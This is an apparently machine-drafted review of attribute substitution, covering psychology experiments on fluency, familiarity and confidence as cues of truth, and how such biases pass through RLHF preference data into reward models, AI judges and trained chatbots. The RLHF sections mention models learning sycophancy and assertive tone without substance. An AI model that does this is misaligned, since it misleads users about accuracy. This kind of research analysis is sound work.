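# Attribute substitution in human raters, reward models and AI judges

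## What attribute substitution is and how human ratings become rewards

Attribute substitution occurs when a person sets out to assess one property of a thing, finds that hard, and assesses an easier property instead, usually without noticing. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), proposed it as the common process behind many known errors of intuition. It matters for artificial intelligence because companies train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers. A rater (a person who scores or compares AI answers) often has to decide whether an answer is correct, and checking can take a long time. The rater can tell at once how easily the text reads (its fluency), how sure it sounds (its assertiveness) and how familiar its claims feel. If raters judge correctness by these impressions, the training data will record the impressions,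 and a model trained on those data may learn to write answers that create them.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened. One answer states that it opened in 1859, which is actually the year digging began. Another gives the correct year but reads "I think it was 1869." The wrong answer sounds more certain because the right one contains a hedge, a phrase that expresses uncertainty. To a rater who doesn't know the date and doesn't look it up, both years are plausible, and the obvious difference between the answers is their tone.

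### An easy question in place of a hard one

Researchers studied heuristics, or mental shortcuts, for almost thirty years without defining the word. In the Nobel lecture *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), Kahneman recalled that the 1974 review written with Amos Tversky had variously described heuristics as principles, processes and sources of cues. The definition Kahneman and Frederick then gave uses two properties. The target attribute is what a person means to judge, and the heuristic attribute, or cue, is a related property that comes to mind more readily. A person judges by heuristic when they use the cue to answer the question about the target. For example, someone estimating what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may in effect report how easily examples of quick breakups come to mind.

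Kahneman's strictest evidence came from a 1973 experiment with Tversky. They wrote a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who was intelligent, orderly, uncreative and given to corny puns, and listed nine fields of graduate study. One group of participants ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Kahneman and Tversky designed the sketch so that Tom resembled students in the less popular fields (resemblance and estimated size correlated at −0.65), and they told the psychology students that it was based on personality tests of dubious validity from Tom's high-school years. Because the sketch was such weak evidence, the psychology students should have given it little weight and favored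 the larger fields. Instead, their likelihood rankings matched the resemblance rankings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

Perhaps the students simply took "likely" to mean "similar". Kahneman took this objection seriously and granted it for some cases: a question about who will win a basketball game is close to a question about which team is stronger. For Tom W. it is hard to believe, since graduate students in psychology can tell probability from resemblance. On Kahneman's account they understood the question and failed to notice that they were answering another one, and people who do notice either adjust the judgment or drop it. (Psychologists have other objections to the theory, which concern how much it explains.)

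A confident tone may still be a useful cue. Kahneman's comparison is with blur, which people use to judge how far away a mountain is. Distant mountains look blurrier, so the cue usually helps, but it misleads in a predictable direction in fog. Similarly, if people and chatbots are right more often when they sound sure, a rater who relies on tone will do better than chance overall but will go wrong in cases like the canal.

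*An indirect debiasing method* (Lee, 2019) restates Kahneman and Frederick's three conditions for substitution: the target attribute is relatively inaccessible, the cue is highly accessible, and deliberate reasoning fails to reject the swap. All three could hold for a rater facing the canal question.

- **The target is hard to access.** A rater who remembers 1869 from school has no use for tone. One who doesn't remember must search for the date or guess.
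- **The cue is easy to access.** Kahneman listed properties that the mind registers without effort, among them similarity, surprisingness, emotional tone and fluency. Assertiveness is missing from the list, though its compilers never meant it to be complete. Recent context can also push a cue forward. In a 1988 survey by Strack, Martin and Schwarz, students' happiness with life and their number of dates last month were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first. With the dating question first, the correlation rose to 0.66.
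- **Deliberate thought lets the swap through.** A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball; how much is the ball? Frederick found that half of a Princeton sample (47 of 93) got this wrong, most people's first impulse being to say 10 cents, although a moment's checking gives 5. Kahneman added that time pressure, a second mental task and even a good mood weaken such checking.

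Working conditions could plausibly affect the third condition. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (*Rater State Bias*, 2026) notes that most people who compare AI answers are paid crowdworkers or contractors. It proposes, as a hypothesis worth testing, that the conditions of the job may shift what they notice and reward.

Lee's experiments tried to vary the conditions for substitution one at a time. Students chose between a tray with 1 red jelly bean in 10 and a tray with 9 in 100, and drawing a red bean won entry to a lottery. The second tray gives a lower chance of winning (9% against 10%), but presumably appeals because nine red beans look like a lot. Of the students who had first seen words such as "probability" flashed for 20 milliseconds, 24% chose it, compared with 45% of the rest. In a follow-up, flashing words for the cue, such as "number" and "many", made no difference,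 which is consistent with the cue already being as accessible as possible. In a different task, priming the target stopped helping when students had to remember a nine-digit number. These results match the theory's predictions, but the evidence is weak because the samples ranged from 84 to 115 business students and the first result was barely significant (p = .039).

### From a comparison to a reward

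Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human ratings to change a model's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is an introduction to the method. Developers use RLHF because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. As a stand-in for one, they collect preference data, which are records of which answers people chose.

A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference, often on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers then commonly reduce the mark to a binary signal of which answer won. This signal doesn't record the rater's reasons, so a vote for the 1859 answer looks the same whether the rater believed the date, liked the directness or clicked the wrong button. Lambert also warns that the chosen answer is often not correct in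 any absolute sense, since it only had to beat the alternative. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (*Mitigating Cognitive Bias*, 2026) points out that this process assumes the preferences people express reflect what they intend, an assumption that can fail when raters substitute one attribute for another.

Developers next fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that reads off a score at the end of the text. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, derives the modern version from it. Give each answer a positive strength p and assume that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Write each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, and divide top and bottom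 by e^(r_A). The result is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Only the gap between scores matters. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) averaged over all pairs. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and stuck.

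In the canal example, suppose 70 in 100 raters (an invented figure) pick the confident but wrong answer, 1859. A reward model that scores both answers equally has an average loss of about 0.69 on those votes. The loss is lowest, about 0.61, when the wrong answer scores ln(0.7/0.3), or roughly 0.85, above the right one. The loss depends only on the scores and the raters' votes, not on which answer is true, so a reward model can minimize it by learning the majority's error.

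One question about a canal would do little harm. But a reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it has to learn which features went with winning. If confident-sounding answers won more often across many thousands of pairs, the model can reduce its training loss by giving points for sounding confident. If those answers were also correct more often, the votes fit both a reward model that tracks correctness and one that tracks tone, and developers may not be able to tell from the votes alone which one they have.

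The last step trains the policy, the language model whose behaviour the developers want to change. In the simplest scheme, rejection sampling, the policy writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring ones. Full reinforcement learning instead raises the probability of high-scoring answers directly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. How far the policy moves depends on how hard the training pushes against that penalty. Neither method needs a person to look at the answers at this stage. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that sound sure, it does so even on prompts that no rater saw.

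### Where an AI judge differs

An AI judge does a similar job, but it is a general language model that has not been fitted to preference data for the task. It receives the question, the two answers and an instruction to say which is better. In the widely used prompt that Lambert's lecture reproduces, the judge gives an explanation and then names a winner or declares a tie. According to *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), an off-the-shelf judge offers the abilities of the strongest models without any extra training, while a reward model with enough data from the right domain can be more accurate and cheaper to run.

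Some evaluators are hybrids of reward models and AI judges. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) covers generative reward models, which write out a judgment before they give a preference. Developers train some of these models to do this. The term "reward model" is also used in different ways, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) counts a model that has only been prompted as a kind of reward model. The useful distinction is whether the evaluator was fitted to a known set of ratings.

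A reward model and a prompted judge can get the same bias from different sources. If a reward model favours the 1859 answer, the likely source is the votes it was trained on. A prompted judge with the same preference never saw those votes. It may have picked up the preference from its pretraining text, a source that *Mitigating Cognitive Bias* also names, or from an earlier round of RLHF on other people's ratings. So when raters, reward models and AI judges all favour confident answers, their agreement is consistent with a shared cause but doesn't establish one.

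### Three claims that can fail separately

The worry that human shortcuts end up in AI behaviour combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Raters swap. People who judge AI answers let fluency, assertiveness or familiarity stand in for correctness.
2. Models inherit the swap. Reward models and AI judges favour the same cues, and they do so because of human ratings.
3. Training enlarges it. A policy trained on those scores shows the cue without the substance more often than it did before training.

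Raters could substitute one attribute for another without affecting models if their errors point in different directions and cancel out across the data, or if developers collect labels from people who look things up. Models could favour assertive text even when raters judged carefully, because of pretraining or some quirk of how reward models learn. A reward model could also have this bias while the policy hardly changes, for instance because the policy almost never hedged to begin with. Lambert writes that biases in preference data are common and can easily pass to the final model. He mentions sycophancy, which is agreeing with what the user believes even when it is false, and a preference for long answers. How easily a bias passes on is a matter of degree and has to be measured separately for each cue.

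### Telling substitution from taste

A rater who prefers the unhedged answer may just dislike hedging, and a developer may reasonably want to satisfy that taste. In attribute substitution, the rater misjudges whether the answer is correct, which leaves different evidence.

The clearest sign of attribute substitution is that a cue changes how correct raters judge an answer to be, even though its actual correctness stays the same. The canal pair can't show this, because its two answers differ in both tone and date, and a rater who picks 1859 may sincerely misremember. A cleaner test uses a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one cue, such as "It was 1869" and "I think it was 1869". The question matters as much as the pair. Raters asked "Which do you prefer?" may answer according to taste, so a better question is "How likely is this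 date to be right?", which is about the target attribute.

Substitution should also increase as checking gets harder. If raters have a search engine and time to use it, tone should lose most of its influence on their judgments of the date, whereas a dislike of hedging would remain. But a sensible rater who can't check should also rely on tone, to the extent that confident-sounding answers are right more often. So if tone has more influence when checking is harder, that counts against mere taste but doesn't by itself show an error. The Tom W. experiment suggests a way to test for error, since its participants relied on a sketch after learning that it was unreliable. Researchers could similarly tell raters that tone carries no information about accuracy in the answers before them, and see whether it still sways them.

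Substitution also differs from preference in whether the person notices the influence of tone. A person who has made the swap thinks they judged the date, won't mention tone when explaining the judgment, and should want to revise it once someone points out the influence. A person who prefers directness will acknowledge that preference and stand by the choice. This test has no clear counterpart for a reward model, which returns a number and has no intention to compare it with. An AI judge does write explanations, but one that leaves out tone doesn't show whether tone affected the score. For models, "substitution" therefore has to mean only that the score follows the cue when correctness is held fixed, and follows it more closely where correctness is harder to determine.

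## Psychology experiments on fluency, confidence and familiarity as signs of truth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have kept a claim's accuracy fixed while varying how easy it is to read, how often people have encountered it or how confident its source sounds, then asked people how true it seems. The evidence is strongest for familiarity. Confident sources persuade mainly when people can't see their mistakes, and the best-known results on legible print have held up poorly in later studies.

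Most of these experiments report a standardised effect size, written d or g, which is the gap between two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, d = 0.13 means that a random rating from the higher group is higher than a random rating from the lower group about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure is about 60% for d = 0.37 and about 64% for d = 0.5.

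### Fluency

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reports the classic experiment on fluency. 229 undergraduates saw 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in clear blue or red on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students called the fainter statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the clear ones more often. Since the colour of a statement has no bearing on whether it is true, this looks like a very pure case of substitution. The effect was small, though, at d = 0.13 according to *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2016).

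Schwarz (2023) explains such results by proposing that people treat the ease of their own thinking as information. On this account, the same feeling of ease makes a thing seem both true and beautiful, even when the ease comes from something irrelevant.

Later experiments on legibility found effects of widely different sizes. Silva and colleagues list an effect of d = 0.12 for the graphic style of the print and, for colour contrast, one effect of 0.51 and others between 1.09 and 1.65. Perhaps people notice fluency mostly when it changes, an idea Wänke and Hansen (2015) discuss as relative fluency. A clear sentence after several faint ones would then feel surprisingly easy to read, and readers would attribute the surprise to its being true. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tested this in two online studies that varied how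 many faint or clear statements came in a row. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did make reading easier. But neither the contrast nor a sudden change in it affected how true the statements seemed. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their data with the published studies, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

Two chatbot answers in the same window have the same font and colour, so wording matters more for this subject than legibility. *Judging fast and slow* (2021), a study of truth judgments under time pressure, cites experiments in which people believed rhyming statements more than non-rhyming ones and concrete wording more than abstract wording. It adds that repetition usually produces the strongest and most reliable effects. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) describe a "truthiness" effect, in which people are more inclined to believe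 a claim shown with a related photograph, even though the photograph provides no evidence for it.

If easy reading encourages people to accept whatever comes to mind, hard reading might make them stop and check. In 2007 Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre gave 40 Princeton students three short problems with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. Students who got the problems in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for the others (p = .03). The finding appeared in at least three bestsellers, including Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

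*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, for a total of 7,367 participants. The average score was 1.43 with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one, and only the original study found a significant benefit. The hard-to-read font also didn't help people with high scores on other tests of ability.

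Meyer and colleagues also found a likely reason for the original result. All of the hard font's benefit came from one problem, about how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. Only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font solved it, compared with 16 of the 20 with the hard font. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the normal-font group had probably done unusually badly. Hard fonts slowed people slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53, but didn't make them more accurate. There is therefore little reason to expect raters to check an answer because it is tiresome to read.

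### Familiarity

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino discovered the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more if one has seen it before. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), they asked people to judge the truth of trivia statements in three sessions. Some statements were repeated in every session, while others were new. Participants rated the repeated statements as truer with each session, and the increase was similar for true and false statements.

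Most later experiments have two phases. Participants first read a list of statements, often rating how interesting each one is, and then judge the truth of a longer list that mixes old statements with new ones. In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) distinguished two ways of measuring the effect. One compares a person's ratings of the same statement the first and second time they see it, and the other compares ratings of repeated and new statements in the second phase. Across 51 studies, the first method gave an average effect of d = 0.39 and the second about 0.50. The second method is closer to a rater's task of comparing one answer with another.

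Of the published studies on the illusory truth effect, 96% had reported a significant effect. Small studies should sometimes fail to detect even a real effect of this size, so some null results may have gone unpublished. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, found signs of this in 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and fewer of them reported weak results than expected. After a correction for this pattern, the average effect was g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Effects still varied a great deal between studies, and the recorded differences in design accounted for only about 37% of that variation.

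Ye and colleagues found that repetition increased belief in false statements about as much as in true ones. The effect also appeared when the repeated statement was reworded, which matters for AI answers because chatbots seldom repeat a claim verbatim. The estimated effect was larger for reworded statements than for verbatim ones (0.63 against 0.36), but the difference wasn't significant, and the first figure rests on 16 results. The effect was smaller for news headlines than for trivia (0.17 against 0.41). As explanations, Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers had picked the trivia for being hard to judge, and that people may read social media more warily.

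Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The trajectory of truth*, tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Repetition made statements seem truer at every interval, but the effect shrank as the delay grew. Overall, repeated statements got an average truth rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. A difference this small can change a judgment that was already close but would rarely overturn a firm one.

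### Why knowing better gives only partial protection

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repeating a statement increased participants' belief in it, whether or not they already knew the answer. Researchers had long assumed that familiarity would sway people only when they didn't know the answer, so that someone who had learned that the Pacific is the largest ocean would not come to believe it was the Atlantic just from reading so twice.

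To explain this, they compared two models of how someone comes to call a statement true. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that they go by fluency, and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have neither to go on. If people consult their knowledge first, the chance that they accept a false statement is

P("true") = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F)G].

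If they go by fluency first and consult knowledge only when the statement doesn't feel easy, the chance is

P("true") = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G.

If a person is certain to retrieve the fact when they try, K = 1. The first formula then gives zero, however often the person has seen the falsehood, while the second gives F, which increases with repetition. Under the second, fluency-first model, a rater who learned at school that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 could still accept 1859 after reading it in several answers, because they might never consult what they know. Fazio and colleagues found that this model fitted their data better.

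*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that conclusion, first on technical grounds. In the knowledge-first formula, F and G appear only in combination, so they can't be estimated separately from the data. The original model also assumed that people recognise falsehoods as easily as truths, although a false statement is a poorer reminder of the relevant fact than a true one. After both problems were fixed, the two models performed about equally well on seven existing datasets, so those datasets can't show which model is better.

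The paper then reports a sharper test, with 198 online participants and some obviously implausible false statements. The effect of repetition was d = 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the fluency-first model fitted them badly. In a second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg saw a hint before each statement. Helpful hints made them far better at telling true from false but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the fluency-first model, but this time its predictions also differed significantly from the data (p = .001).

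Repetition can have a smaller measured effect on belief in implausible statements even if knowledge doesn't block it. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) combined a simulation with a preregistered experiment and concluded that repetition adds to belief in every kind of statement. When nearly everyone rejects a claim, a small increase in belief changes few answers, so the effect looks smaller at the extremes. This is a reason not to read too much into the three effect sizes, but it doesn't explain why one model fitted the 2025 data so much better.

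The order in which people use knowledge and fluency is therefore unresolved, but researchers on both sides found that repetition had some effect on belief in claims that people had good reason to reject. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) found the same for claims that ran against participants' own views. Expertise should help raters, mostly because experts make better judgments overall, but familiarity may still influence them.

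### Confidence

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated various stocks' chances of rising. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the estimates roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates than the results justified. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

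In the third experiment, Price and Stone also asked how many of each adviser's judgments had been right, and found that the adviser's confidence influenced the answer. Simply liking decisive people wouldn't change estimates of their accuracy. Price and Stone called this shortcut, judging accuracy by confidence, the confidence heuristic.

Thomas and McFadyen had earlier used the same name for a theory in which following the more confident speaker is sensible. Suppose two people want the same outcome but have different information, and each speaks only as confidently as their evidence warrants. If the less confident person defers, the pair will act on the better evidence without having to discuss all of it. The theory doesn't apply when a speaker has a reason to sound sure whatever the evidence, as a used-car dealer does.

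Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested the theory with real money. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to match a police-style composite picture to one of nine photographs. One partner's composite was a good likeness, while the other's didn't strongly resemble anyone. The partners could talk for up to two minutes but couldn't see each other's composite. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one and nothing if they disagreed.

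Students with the good likeness were more confident (70 against 57 on a 100-point scale) and persuaded their partners on 61% of trials, while the partner with the poor likeness prevailed on 32%. A second experiment, with 82 students, replaced the faces with simple shapes that participants had to match by size. The better-informed partner prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. In a third experiment, with 78 students, the results were similar whether pairs spoke face to face or typed messages, although Pulford and colleagues had expected face-to-face pairs to do better. Confidence evidently comes across in writing, even without voice or facial expression.

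These experiments are better evidence that it helps to follow confident people than that a confident tone alone persuades. Pulford and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence and let it influence people's confidence. A partner who gave way may have been responding to tone, to a convincing description of someone's ears, or to the better-informed person's tendency to suggest an answer first. Testing the effect of tone alone requires advisers whose confidence is unrelated to their accuracy.

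Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie (2007) found in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* that an error in hypothetical eyewitness testimony badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less damage to a hesitant witness's. Tenney and colleagues later proposed that people presume a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's accuracy until they get evidence against it.

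This seems to contradict Price and Stone's results. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the difference lay in how easily people could check an adviser's accuracy. They asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with a chance to win prizes for accuracy. Each participant received advice from a fictional adviser who was, on average, either about 95% or about 30% sure. For the first five photographs, the advice was either always correct or always wrong by two to four 10-pound bands, and participants learned the true weight each time. With this feedback, confidence helped accurate advisers, but confident advisers who were inaccurate got low credibility ratings.

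In a second study, Sah and colleagues made the feedback unavailable or charged for it. Confident advisers were now influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying information about the adviser's record. If raters behave the same way, they will check assertive answers less often than hesitant ones, and the errors they miss will be disproportionately in assertive answers.

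### Are people wrong to use these cues?

Much of the case against attribute substitution as a theory starts from the fact that cues such as familiarity and fluency often do indicate truth. Silva and colleagues give two reasons why familiar claims tend to be true. People mostly say what they believe, and an event has only one true date but many possible false ones, so the true date should come up more often than any one false date. Ease of reading can also be informative, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. Ye and colleagues accept that fluency can be a legitimate sign of truth, but argue that the illusion arises when people mistake the ease that comes from mere repetition for evidence.

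If people use fluency because it has usually led them to the right answer, they should be able to learn the opposite rule. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) showed that they can. Participants judged easy statements, such as one calling Aristotle a Japanese philosopher, and learned after each whether they were right. All the true statements were printed in faint colours and all the false ones in clear colours. When participants then judged difficult statements without feedback, they treated faint print as a sign of truth. In a further experiment, people who had learned to distrust clear print also believed new statements more than repeated ones.

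If colour contrast has no effect on untrained readers, as Aktepe and Heck's results suggest, Unkelbach's participants may have learned a new rule about colour instead of reversing an old one about ease. The carry-over to repetition is harder to explain that way, because the training never linked repeated statements to falsehood. In an experiment with 45 students, Silva and colleagues found that the link between repetition and truth was harder to reverse than the link between contrast and truth. They had predicted this, reasoning that a short training session must compete with a lifetime in which repeated claims were usually true.

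The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators go further and treat heuristics as efficient rules, which in the right setting can beat more elaborate reasoning. One of them is the recognition heuristic: if you have heard of only one of two cities, infer that it is the larger. Its value depends on its validity,

α = R / (R + W),

where R is the number of such pairs in which the recognised city really is larger and W the number in which it isn't. The rule beats guessing whenever α is above 0.5. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer reported that German students did better than American students at saying whether San Diego or San Antonio was larger. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, which was the right answer, and the Americans knew too much to use the rule.

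This defence holds only where α stays high. Raters trust confident speakers because, in their experience, people often hesitate when they don't know something. A language model may not hesitate when it doesn't know, and then trusting its confidence will mislead raters. This is consistent with Gigerenzer's argument, since he holds that a rule is only as good as its fit with its environment. His disagreement with Kahneman is partly about which environments are typical.

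In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), Gigerenzer also objected that labels such as "representativeness" are too vague. They don't specify when people will use which cue, so they can account for almost any result after the fact. The same objection applies to attribute substitution if a researcher sees an odd judgment and then looks for an easier question that would explain it. It doesn't apply to the Tom W. experiment, because Kahneman and Tversky had one group rate resemblance and used those ratings to predict another group's judgments. Studies of AI answers can avoid the problem in the same way if some people rate how assertive each answer sounds and different people judge whether it is correct.

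A third dispute concerns the claim that people don't notice the swap. In *Bats, Balls, and Substitution Sensitivity* (2013), De Neys, Rossi and Houdé gave people the bat-and-ball problem and a similar problem in which the tempting answer was correct. People who gave the tempting wrong answer to the first problem were less confident in it than in their answer to the second. So they had some sense that something was wrong, but not enough to correct it. "Usually without noticing" is therefore too strong if it means that people feel no doubt, though they may still not know where the doubt comes from. In AI training, a rater's doubt could be informative, but a record of which answer the rater preferred leaves it out.

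The evidence that attribute substitution has the most trouble explaining comes from studies of time pressure. If a quick impression supplies the answer and slower thought corrects it, people in a hurry should rely on familiarity more. *Judging fast and slow* found that time pressure did not increase the illusory truth effect, and Ye and colleagues found no clear difference between studies that limited the time for judgment and studies that didn't. Both papers discuss an alternative called the referential theory, which holds that a statement seems true when it connects with many things in memory that agree with one another, and that repetition strengthens those connections. On that view, people who believe a repeated claim are checking it against what they remember, which is a reasonable way to judge truth, but the claim has altered their memory. The illusory truth effect is well established,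 but whether it is an example of attribute substitution is much less certain than most accounts suggest.

### From trivia to paid ratings

Paid raters may be susceptible to these effects even if they try harder than students. Ye and colleagues cite work in which the illusory truth effect persisted when participants had an incentive to be accurate, and other work in which it hardly varied with cognitive ability. Sah and colleagues also rewarded accuracy, and confident advisers were still more persuasive when checking was costly. A rater who never learns whether the answer they chose was correct is in much the same position as Sah and colleagues' participants.

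Other features of the work could make raters less susceptible. Psychologists usually choose statements that participants can't verify, and forbid them to look anything up, whereas raters may have a search engine and some knowledge of the topic. Raters are also asked to evaluate what they read, and people who judge a statement's accuracy when they first read it seem to be less affected by repetition later. The effect is also smaller for news headlines than for trivia, which is another reason not to apply the trivia figures directly to raters.

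Unlike a one-line statement, a chatbot's answer may contain twenty claims, some of them right, along with reasons, examples and formatting, and the rater often gives a single verdict on all of it. An assured tone throughout a long answer might influence raters more than it does in one sentence, or the content might give them so much else to go on that tone hardly matters. The trivia experiments can't show which is true, and the advice experiments mostly concern numbers and simple choices.

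Rating may also make claims familiar. If a rater compares several answers to one prompt, all written by the same model, a false claim that the model tends to make will appear repeatedly. Repetition makes a claim more believable even when it is paraphrased, so the rater could find the claim more believable in the fourth answer than in the first. This is only an inference from the laboratory work, but if it is right, familiarity would favour the errors that a model makes most consistently.

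The participants also differ from many raters. Nearly all the studies that Ye and colleagues collected come from Europe and North America, with one article each from Asia and South America. In most of the familiarity experiments, participants judge how true a statement is, whereas raters often say only which answer they prefer.

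## Experiments with people who rate AI answers

Since 2023, researchers have varied the style of AI answers and asked people to rate their accuracy or quality. These experiments give strong evidence that an assertive tone makes people more likely to think an answer is correct. The evidence on fluency is weak and partly contradictory. None of the experiments varied how familiar an answer's claims were, so the evidence on familiarity still comes from laboratory work with trivia and headlines.

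### The first experiment on tone

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction before each request set the style. One version asked for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive answer, and another for a cautious and uncertain one, as if the model didn't know the topic. A third asked for simple words suitable for a child, and a fourth for long words and technical terms.

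This produced 1,500 answers, and crowdworkers made 7,200 annotations of them. One group scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. A second marked which types of error it contained, including factual errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex it was. Because different people judged tone and accuracy, nobody's opinion of an answer's accuracy could affect their rating of its tone. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

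| Style of answer | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, but the researchers found more errors in the assertive answers. If every error that the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught more than half of the faulty cautious answers, about a fifth of the faulty ordinary ones and about a tenth of the faulty assertive ones. The complexity of an answer made no significant difference to how often they marked errors.

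The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they can't have done much of this. They earned 60p for checking a pair of answers for seven types of error, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

The error checks are a weak point of the study. The researchers who did them knew what they were testing and could see each answer's tone, so they may have searched the assertive answers harder. Their percentages also correspond to only 14 faulty answers out of 57 assertive ones and 6 out of 48 cautious ones, too few to be sure that the assertive answers had more errors. But the crowdworkers' marks would be right only if assertive answers had far fewer errors, and the researchers found no sign of that.

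The hidden instructions also changed the content of the answers, not just their tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Models also refused to answer 24% of the time when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% normally, although the table excludes refusals. The answers are therefore not counterfactual pairs, and some of the difference in the crowdworkers' marks may come from content.

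In an earlier part of the study, with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues looked for a halo effect, in which a general impression of something affects ratings of its individual properties. They sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. A correct recipe for sloe gin is still correct when it appears under a request to summarise a news story, and the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Crowdworkers rightly marked the misplaced answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting didn't change.

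This pattern fits attribute substitution quite well, since repetition is easy to see, while checking facts takes work. But the crowdworkers may simply have judged answers against the prompt, which contains the relevant facts for a summary or a product description. They could reasonably call a summary of the wrong article factually incorrect, whatever the instructions said.

Hosking and colleagues used a regression to see which errors lowered the overall quality scores. Refusing to answer mattered most, and factual errors mattered much less. Assertiveness and quality were strongly correlated, at 0.68. This doesn't show that a confident tone caused the high scores, partly because raters scored how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and good answers tend to be persuasive.

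### Changing only the tone

Later experiments did more to separate tone from content. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people directly about the target attribute, the probability that an AI's answer was correct. In their second experiment, 179 people judged three models' answers to exam or trivia questions. Each answer stated that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers showed each question about equally often in every style, so the wording didn't depend on how likely the answer was to be right.

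People's estimates rose with each step in stated certainty, for all three models and both kinds of question. The shortest messages contained only the model's answer and how sure it was, so versions with different stated certainty form almost ideal counterfactual pairs. Longer messages allow a less controlled comparison because a model told to sound unsure often added reasons for doubt.

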